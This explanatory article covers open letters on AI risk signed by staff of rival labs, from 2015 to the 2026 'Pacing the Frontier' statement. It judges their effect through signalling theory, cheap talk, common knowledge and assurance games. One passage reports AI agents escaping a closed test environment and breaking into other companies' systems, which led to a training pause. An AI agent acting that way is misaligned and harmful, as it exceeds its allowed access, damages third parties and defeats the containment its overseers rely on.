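# Open letters and statements on AI risk signed by researchers from rival labs

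## The statements and how to judge their effect

Since 2015, researchers and executives at competing AI companies have repeatedly signed the same public statements about the risks of AI. In January 2015 they recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. In May 2023 they warned that AI might cause human extinction. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI progress if that becomes necessary.

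Most of the relevant signers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. These labs sell similar products and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so a lab that holds a model back for three more months of testing can lose customers and staff to a rival that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Everyone may be safer if the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

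Shared signatures attract attention because a company that warns the public about its own product normally gives its competitors an advantage, but in these statements the competitors' staff sign the same warning. The signers also know things that outsiders don't, since they work with models before the public sees them. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, said that agreement across an industry with "many bitter rivalries" should be taken as a warning.

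A cross-lab statement is a public text whose signers work, or have worked, at two or more competing labs. Many famous AI letters barely meet this definition. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers called for a six-month pause on the largest models, but few of them came from the leading labs, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

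Two technical worries recur in the texts. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing much of the work of building their more capable successors. The worries compound each other. Nolan points out that misalignment may not show until a system has more autonomy, and by then it could be designing the next system faster than people can check.

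Companies respond with voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces, and with safety frameworks, which are labs' written policies on the safeguards their models need at each level of capability. According to Nolan, OpenAI has promised to halt development if a model reaches "critical", the top tier of its framework, and to resume only once it has stronger safeguards.

### The five main statements

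The number of signatures depends on the date of the count. The 2015 letter had just over 70 signers on the day of its release, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Its host page, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now shows 11,251. The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers agreed on at a conference in California, had passed 1,500 signatures when the Centre wrote up the meeting in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now shows 5,720. The 2026 statement opened with 1,134 names, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and had 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it within the week.

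| Statement | Date | Organiser | Request, and to whom | Signers | Labs represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence | 11 January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on robust and beneficial AI; no named addressee, in effect AI researchers | Over 70 at release; 11,251 later | DeepMind, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Vicarious |
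| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Follow 23 principles, among them cooperation to avoid cutting corners on safety; mainly AI developers | Over 1,500 in the first weeks; 5,720 later | IBM among the signers; the head of DeepMind spoke at the conference |
| Statement on AI Risk | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority; no named addressee | More than 350 at release | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Inflection AI, Stability AI, xAI |
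| A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence | 4 June 2024 | Current and former lab employees | Let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation; AI companies | 13 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic (one former employee) |
| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development; US government | 1,134 at launch; 1,324 within a week | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Thinking Machines |

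Pacing, the key word in the 2026 text, means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily halting development. The names of the two organising nonprofits come from The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Mistral's place in the last row comes from Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

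The five rows are not independent samples of opinion, because some people signed more than one statement. Ilya Sutskever signed in 2015 as a researcher at Google, in 2023 as chief scientist of OpenAI and in 2026 from his new company, Safe Superintelligence. Anca Dragan backed the Asilomar principles as an assistant professor at Berkeley and the 2026 statement as Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. *Individual Signatories*, the list of names behind a separate campaign for "red lines" on AI, includes staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI who also signed the 2026 statement.

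### Who signs, and on whose behalf

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. Each of them can change what his company does, so a reader can fairly compare the company's conduct with the statement he signed. Chief scientists such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta, who both signed in 2026, have less control. They shape what their labs research, and losing them would hurt the labs, but they seldom decide budgets or release dates alone.

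An ordinary engineer's signature changes little by itself, but many such signatures together work as a crude opinion poll, for which the share of staff who signed is more informative than the total. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the 2026 list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day, has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. That evening Andrew Trask divided slightly later counts by headcounts from LinkedIn and got 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, figures that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The Google figure is probably too high, because the signers include people from Google Cloud and other divisions while the headcount seems to cover DeepMind only. At each lab, the share who signed is also only the minimum share who agree,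 since people who didn't sign may have disagreed or may never have seen the text.

Employees sometimes sign statements that their leaders do not. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic among the signers, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but nobody from the corporate leadership of any of the three. The chief executive of the Chinese lab Z.ai did sign. Two years earlier, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed a one-sentence warning that required nothing specific of them. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that when executives decide whether to sign a statement,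 what it asks for matters as much to them as the danger it describes.

Former employees no longer report to the company's managers, so they can speak more freely, though some may still feel pressure to stay quiet. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) had 13 signers, eight of whom had already left the company listed beside their name. The first of its four requests was that companies stop using non-disparagement agreements, or a former employee's financial stake, to silence criticism about risk. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. An anonymous signature adds to the count but puts no reputation behind it, so it is weak evidence of conviction and better evidence of how safe people feel about speaking. In 2026, 267 of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous, a little under a quarter.

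Nearly all of these signatures are personal and commit only the signer. The site that hosts *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) carries a notice that signers comment "in a personal capacity". Meta's chief scientist signed it on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reported. But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that frontier development may one day accelerate so much that the world will have to pace it. According to Axios, Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which makes it harder to separate a petition by employees from their employer's position.

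Even a company's endorsement of a statement is not binding. By comparison, a company joins the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI only when someone with "sufficient authority to bind the provider" signs the form, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Regulators then monitor whether the company keeps to the code, though it may withdraw at any time. None of the five statements has comparable arrangements for signing and monitoring.

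### Four kinds of change, three tests

Some people think signing such a statement risks nothing and commits the signer to nothing. Others value the signatures for creating common knowledge, so that each lab knows its rivals are worried and knows that they know it too. A third group thinks the statements mainly serve the companies. All three views have testable implications, because a statement that matters should be followed by some change in how labs behave.

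The easiest thing for a lab to change is what it says in blog posts, testimony to legislators and endorsements. Committing money and staff to safety is harder, since every researcher or chip assigned to safety testing is unavailable for the next product. A lab can easily publish written rules, such as a safety framework or a policy on whistleblowers, but following them becomes hard when they forbid something profitable. The hardest change is restraint, which means delaying or giving up training, release or revenue for the sake of safety.

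If the danger is anywhere near as large as the signers believe, restraint is the change that would matter most, so it is reasonable to look for it after all five statements. It would be unfair to expect it from every one, though, because they asked for different things. The 2015 signers recommended research, so the natural measures of their effect are money and staff. Hilton and colleagues wanted new rules inside companies, and anyone can check whether companies adopted them. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting hoped that their principles would supply "aspirational goals" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter*, 2017), which makes it hard to say what would count as breaking one. The 2023 sentence is vaguer still. The 2026 signers asked the government for tools but did not ask any lab to slow down immediately, so a lab that kept training models in August 2026 broke no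 promise.

Whatever the change, three tests apply. Did it come after the statement? Would it have come anyway? Did it last under competition?

Published dates can mislead anyone checking the order of events. The Future of Life Institute's page for the 2015 letter is dated 28 October 2015, but *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), the institute's announcement, appeared on 11 January. Anyone who trusted the later date would wrongly conclude that everything labs did that spring and summer came before the letter.

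It is much harder to tell whether a change would have happened anyway. In an invented example, 200 employees of two rival labs, Northlake and Corvid, sign a letter in March asking for more safety testing. Northlake doubles its testing team in June, and newspapers credit the letter. But the letter didn't cause the hiring, because Northlake's board had approved the new posts in January, after a hospital chain threatened to cancel its contract unless the company tested its models better. The increase doesn't fully last either, as Northlake moves half of the new testers to product work after Corvid releases a stronger model in November.

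Outsiders rarely see a real lab's board minutes, but they can compare labs whose leaders signed a statement with labs whose leaders didn't. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed and that Meta's leaders had not. If the first three labs changed course afterwards and Meta didn't, that would be only weak evidence of an effect, because the labs differed to begin with. By Trask's figures, Anthropic's staff signed the 2026 statement at about five times the rate of Google's, and a company with a larger share of worried employees would probably spend more on safety even without a letter.

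It is too early to judge whether any changes labs made in response to the 2026 statement will last, because only about four months have passed. A rule or a budget is tested when a rival pulls ahead or money runs short.

A real case of the Northlake problem also occurred in July 2026. On the 21st, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Pacing the Frontier appeared a week later, signed by more than 300 OpenAI employees. OpenAI also paused its own model training, an expensive form of restraint. Altman said the breach had forced the pause, Axios reported, but a simple timeline of that summer could suggest that the pause was linked to the statement. Nolan's reporting suggests that the breach also alarmed people inside the labs, so it may have prompted some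 of the signatures too.

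## The view that signing costs nothing

The simplest explanation of the statements is that people signed them because they already agreed with them and had nothing to lose. If so, the signatures tell outsiders very little about what the labs will do next. The argument has four premises:

1. The texts bind no one, including the companies that endorsed the 2026 statement.
2. The texts name no act that the signer must perform. The 2023 signers wanted the risk of extinction to be a "global priority" but didn't specify whose priority, or at what cost. The 2026 signers addressed their request to the US government.
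3. A signer who acts against the text pays no penalty, since nobody checks.
4. A lab that doesn't care about the danger can sign as easily as one that does.

The 2024 right-to-warn letter fits this argument least well, because it set out specific duties for companies and some of its signers risked money by speaking. But most of the signers had left their companies and couldn't carry out the requests themselves.

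The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A promise with no penalty attached can still be informative if only honest people bother to make it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can identify able applicants before seeing them work. In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and more able workers are worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs a less able worker *y* and a more able worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

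Suppose "enough" is 1.5. A less able worker who studied that much would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 he gets without studying, so he doesn't study. A more able worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she does. The employer can now tell them apart, although education in this model makes nobody more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has the same effect. If the requirement fell to nearly zero, everyone would meet it and the employer could no longer tell them apart.

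Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs the better type less. Without that difference, both types make the same choice, however high the cost. Pausing a training run might lose two equally large labs the same revenue, but a lab that fears its own model also gets something it wants from the pause. Its net cost is lower, so a pause can be a costly signal in Spence's sense.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines its subject as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages", which describes most of the cross-lab statements well. Farrell and Rabin think such messages can still be informative. In one of their examples, a company called Rayco wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an easy one if it is low. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants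 it regardless of her ability, her word is useless. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true.

A lab's claim to be worried about AI is probably closer to the second case. Worried researchers prefer to work for careful companies, and regulators may trust such companies more, so a careless lab also has reason to look careful.

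Promises about future conduct must pass another test, which is whether the speaker has a reason to keep the promise if the listener believes it. Promises fail this test in a prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin give an example in which two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one works hard, he gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Each does better by slacking whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to keep a promise to work hard. Talk is more promising if each side prefers to show restraint as long as the other does too, and the case for using statements to coordinate depends on that possibility.

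The theory of cheap talk also helps explain why joint statements are so vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when a speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's, the speaker can credibly reveal only which broad range the truth falls in. Suppose a researcher has a private estimate of the risk of disaster, which listeners initially consider equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100%. She wants them to believe a figure 10 points higher than her own. If she could state exact numbers, she would add 10, and listeners would learn to subtract it.

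Two broad messages avoid this problem. If "low" means below 30% and "high" means above it, listeners guess 15% when they hear "low" and 65% when they hear "high". A researcher whose real figure is 30% wants them to believe 40%, which is equally far from both guesses, so she has no reason to prefer either message. Researchers below 30% prefer to say "low" and those above it prefer to say "high", so both messages are honest. If the bias is 25 points or more, even these two messages stop being credible and listeners learn nothing.

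A signature is a crude message, because a list of names doesn't show what each signer believes about the risk. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, put the chance of doom above 80% in 2023, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 70%, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Both signed that year's statement on extinction. So did the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote two days later that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction.

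### How much one signature should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts a size on the problem. Call a lab sincere if it would give up some revenue or time to reduce the danger, and suppose that half of all labs are sincere. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) When a free statement comes along, 90% of the sincere labs sign it, and so do 80% of the insincere ones, because it is good publicity. Out of 200 labs, 90 sincere and 80 insincere ones sign, so the chance that a given signer is sincere is

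90 / (90 + 80) ≈ 53%.

It was 50% before anyone signed. Now make signing expensive, so that only 30% of sincere labs and 5% of insincere labs do it. Of the same 200 labs, 30 sincere and 5 insincere ones sign, and the chance becomes

30 / (30 + 5) ≈ 86%.

Once a lab signs, the odds that it is sincere equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of sincere labs' signing rate to insincere labs' signing rate. That ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, for the free statement and 30/5, or 6, for the expensive one. Far fewer labs sign the expensive statement, but each signature on it is much stronger evidence of sincerity.

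Refusing to sign the free statement is stronger evidence about a lab's sincerity than signing it. Of the 30 labs that refuse, 20 are insincere, so a refusal lowers the chance that a lab is sincere from 50% to 33%.

Repeated signatures are weaker evidence of a lab's sincerity than they might seem, because the decisions to sign aren't independent. An insincere lab that signs one statement for the publicity will probably sign the next nine for the same reason. If the decisions were independent, signing ten statements that required nothing of the lab would raise the chance that it was sincere to about 76%.

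The 80% figure is the most open to dispute. If only 40% of insincere labs would sign, a signature would raise the chance of sincerity to 69%, which is worth knowing. Signing may also have drawbacks for some people, since Meta's leaders stayed off the 2023 statement and almost a quarter of the first signers in 2026 hid their names. An employee may therefore risk something by signing even when the employer risks almost nothing.

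### Whether the signers were already worried

If the statements only expressed an existing sentiment, surveys from before each statement should show it. One survey from before the 2015 letter does. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016; short version 2014), asked experts how the development of highly capable machine intelligence would turn out. The experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result for humanity at about one in three.

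The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is much larger. It questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in October 2023, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction on a differently worded question, which assumed that machines would come to outperform people at every task.

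Some researchers distrust these numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, complaining in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* of "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism specified. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Who answers can greatly affect the result. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the extinction question before the talks began. Using the survey to explain the 2023 statement is also a problem because the statement came out five months before the survey.

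The evidence from before the 2026 statement is more direct, because some of it comes from people at the labs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier labs and four who had left one. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, the same danger that the 2026 signers described ten months later. The sample is too small and selective to give a percentage for the whole profession, since 182 people were invited and ten of those who accepted came through personal contacts and recommendations. But the interviews show that the worry was already well established among the kind of people who later signed.

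For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over several rounds. The experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, and put the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers or states at 16.6%. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a financial disaster could qualify and the figures aren't comparable with estimates of extinction.

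In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). It appeared in November 2026, too late to show what researchers thought before they signed in July.

On balance, the surveys support the claim that the sentiment came first, strongly for 2026 and reasonably well for 2015, but they don't settle the question for 2023. They also make it hard to argue that the signers are pretending to be afraid. If the signatures are empty, the more likely reason is that the fear is real but doesn't change what the labs do.

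### Why the signers keep building

Many people react to the statements by asking why anyone who believed them would keep building AI. The Carnegie Endowment asked why tech companies are trying to create something that their own chief executives acknowledge is "an existential threat". It posed the question when introducing Jon Bateman's interview with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

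The question is hardest for researchers who consider the risk high but keep working at AI companies, since an engineer who thought a bridge was that dangerous would not normally keep working on it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed in 2026, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

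Signers reply that stopping alone would hand the lead to a rival. *Pacing the Frontier* refers to the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, a signer at OpenAI, wrote in a comment that thezvi reprinted that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Some signers also stay at their labs because they work on safety and think that leaving would make things worse.

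The prisoner's dilemma shows that this reply is coherent, and outsiders describe the same pressure. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that labs need to show investors that revenue is growing and that "holding a model back is expensive".

But if competition forces a sincere lab to keep building, its conduct looks exactly like an insincere lab's, and a signature that involves no sacrifice does little to distinguish them. The reply also covers only the most drastic act, giving up the race. A lab can do a good deal about safety while still competing, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote when he signed that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

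Some people have since taken steps that demand more than a signature. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and told the BBC that there was a strong chance "we could all die in the immediate future" unless progress slowed. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. That commitment comes closer to Spence's condition than any signature does, because a lab with more to hide would lose more by keeping it. But it becomes a costly signal only once the evaluators have that access and are free to report what they find.

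John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, had leaned towards thinking that the calls for a slowdown were "purely performative". By mid-September he had decided that this "almost doesn't matter", he said in TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, an article with the same name as the statement. He thought such calls had little effect even if they were sincere, because the United States and China were both determined to keep going.

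### The complaint that the wording is too soft

Soares thinks the danger is worse than the signers wrote, and he criticised the 2026 text clause by clause in a piece that thezvi reprinted. The text opens by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that the outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed like this about its safety.

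His most useful objection is that people can approve of the phrase "address emerging risks" without agreeing on anything important. A member of the public might take it to mean the present problem of models breaking out of test environments, while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that "security measures" and "oversight" would do much against self-improving superintelligence, and suggested that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Still, he was glad the statement existed and called it progress.

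thezvi agreed that the phrase about emerging risks was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defended the choice. The word "stop", he argued, would have driven away many signers. At least one of them, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, holds a view much darker than the text. He endorsed it as written while putting the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40%, in a comment quoted by thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

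Soares and thezvi describe the trade-off one would expect from Sobel and Crawford's model. Broad wording lets people with different beliefs and interests send the same message, which makes the message less informative. A text containing the word "stop" might have attracted 200 signatures instead of more than 1,000, but each would have been better evidence of what the signer was prepared to accept. Whether that would have been a better statement depends on whether its readers in government respond more to the number of signers or to how strongly they are committed.

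### What would prove the view wrong

If signing requires no sacrifice, we would expect labs whose staff signed to show no more restraint afterwards than comparable labs whose staff didn't, though they might talk more about safety and publish more policies. We would also expect statements to become milder as organisers seek more senior signers, and senior people to drop out when a statement calls for a major sacrifice by their own companies.

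The view would be seriously weakened if a lab accepted a large loss because its people had signed. Board minutes or testimony from several executives would be good evidence if they showed that a release was delayed after staff held their leaders to a statement. OpenAI's pause in July 2026 doesn't qualify, since Altman attributed it to the breach. Proof that signatories are penalized for going against a statement would also weaken the view, though less. For instance, researchers might resign over a decision and cite their chief executive's signature as the reason.

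## The view that signing helps rivals coordinate

A signature may change what rival labs do even if it reveals little about the lab that gives it. Suppose two labs would each slow down if they trusted the other to do the same. Each needs enough confidence in what the other will do, not proof that the other is virtuous, and a public statement might supply some of that confidence. People who hold this view think the statements matter for what the signers learn about one another, so it doesn't trouble them that the signers were worried long before they signed.

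### Common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). In the entry's example, every student in a class has heard that the teacher will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who knows. When one student says it aloud, they all learn that the others already knew, even though they learn nothing new about the teacher.

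Announcing what everyone already knows can change what people do. In another of the entry's examples, people at a picnic can see sauce on other people's faces but not on their own. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only messy ones. Each sees one messy face, and neither wipes. Then the cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy people have wiped their faces. Ann waits at the first ring because Ben could be the only messy one. But if he were, he would have seen only clean faces and wiped his own at once. When he doesn't, Ann realises that she must be messy too. Ben reasons the same way, and both wipe at the second ring. Both could already see that someone was messy, but until the cook announced it, Ann didn't know that Ben knew.

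*Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001) applied the idea to politics and advertising. One example is Egypt, which held the price of a loaf of bread constant for nearly thirty years. When President Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, people rioted. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly mixed in cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had shrunk, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed, so they had less reason to expect others to join a protest.

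From a public list of signatures, a lab's chief scientist can learn that her counterpart at a rival lab is worried about AI risk. An anonymous survey can show her only how many researchers are worried. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, it wrote that people find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of AI, and that it wanted to open up discussion and "create common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. John Schulman, who signed that statement as a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* three years later, saying that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

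People seem to treat public information differently, even though nobody reasons through endless layers of "she knows that he knows". *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014) describes experiments in which participants chose whether to attempt something risky that would pay off only if a partner joined in. More of them tried when a loudspeaker had broadcast the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger had told both, or when each had learned them privately.

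### Hidden opinions and thresholds

Common knowledge matters most when people have been hiding what they think. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people who dislike their government often hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. This makes the government look unshakeable. But if a minor event makes the opposition seem slightly larger, a few people stop hiding their views, which makes it seem larger still and encourages others to do the same. The East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part in them.

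People can be badly wrong about what those around them believe. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% thought most white people in their area did.

There are signs of a milder version of this at the labs. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* describes the 2023 statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private. In 2026 the blogger thezvi took the number of signatures as strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, became more optimistic about how the world would handle AI, largely because of the statement. Both men follow the labs closely, so if the support surprised them, it probably surprised some people inside the labs too. But both wanted the statement to succeed, which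 may have biased their interpretation.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much a group's behavior can depend on a few individuals. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she does. Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to sign a letter, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first signs without any company, the second signs because one person has, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first employee would sign, even though the group's opinions would be almost identical.

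A letter can fail to attract signers even when many people agree with it, because some will sign only if enough others already have. Organisers can get around this by collecting names first and publishing them together. The 2026 statement opened with more than 1,100 names, so anyone willing to sign alongside a thousand others could do so on the first day. By the next day, thezvi reported, the total had grown by only about 8%, to 1,224, so there was no immediate cascade. Perhaps most people willing to sign had already done so.

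Researchers are also much more willing to sign a statement than to slow down their work. An engineer might sign once fifty colleagues have, but still resist a pause that would cancel her project.

### An assurance game for two labs

The decision to slow down rests with a handful of companies. Suppose two labs each choose whether to pace or to race, and the payoffs to either lab are as follows (the numbers are invented):

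| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab paces | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would show restraint if it were confident enough that the other would too. If both labs pace, a lab that starts racing alone sees its payoff drop from 4 to 3. If both race, a lab that stops alone sees its payoff drop from 2 to 0. Either situation can therefore last, although both labs prefer the first.

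Let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. A lab can expect 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Pacing pays more when

4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

A lab that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pace will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both pace. If the rival has the same doubts, it will race too, which confirms both labs' doubts.

A joint statement could lift *p* over the line. Suppose that sincere labs have the payoffs in the table and insincere labs always race. As in the earlier example, 90% of sincere labs and 80% of insincere ones sign a free statement. If each lab initially puts the chance that its rival is sincere at 65%, it races. Once the rival has signed, that estimate rises to

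(0.65 × 0.9) / (0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.8) ≈ 68%,

which is just over two-thirds. The signature is still weak evidence, but it can tip a decision that was already close. For a lab that started at 50%, the same signature raises the estimate to only 53%, and the lab keeps racing.

But even a sincere rival will hold back only if it expects the first lab to do the same, so each lab must also consider what the other believes about it. If the two had exchanged private letters, each might wonder whether the other had believed its letter. When both names appear on one public page, each lab can see that the other has the same evidence. The statement makes joint restraint possible, but both labs may still go on racing, because each will race if it expects the other to.

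Restraint is harder with more labs. Suppose there are five, and if even one races, the result is spoiled for every lab that paces. A lab needs to be at least two-thirds sure that all four rivals will pace. If the four decide independently, each must be slightly more than 90% likely to pace, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66, just under two-thirds.

A published list also shows who didn't sign. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the prominent names in 2026. Axios reported that American labs and policymakers feared losing the lead to China if they slowed down alone. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and one of the signers, thought a commitment by the United States and China would be enough to start with. The 2026 statement also has a drawback as a way to build confidence, because it describes the pressure on every company not to slow down alone and so reminds each lab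 that its rivals will probably keep racing for now.

### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the economist Robert Aumann argued that promises prove little even in an assurance game. Farrell and Rabin retell his example with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. Artemis therefore wants Calliope to hunt stag even if she plans to hunt rabbits herself, because she catches more rabbits without competition. Artemis would promise to hunt stag in either case, so Calliope learns nothing from the promise.

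The same is true of the two labs. A lab that intends to race gets 3 if its rival paces and only 2 if the rival races, so it has a reason to sign a text that encourages rivals to pace. But a lab that expects its rival to believe the promise does best by keeping it, because it gets 4 if it paces too and only 3 if it races. Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still do "a good deal" to get the hunters to hunt the stag.

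If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where talk alone can't help. If *p* is the chance that the other lab doesn't race, a lab can expect 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, from racing. That is more than the 4*p* it can expect from not racing, whatever the value of *p*.

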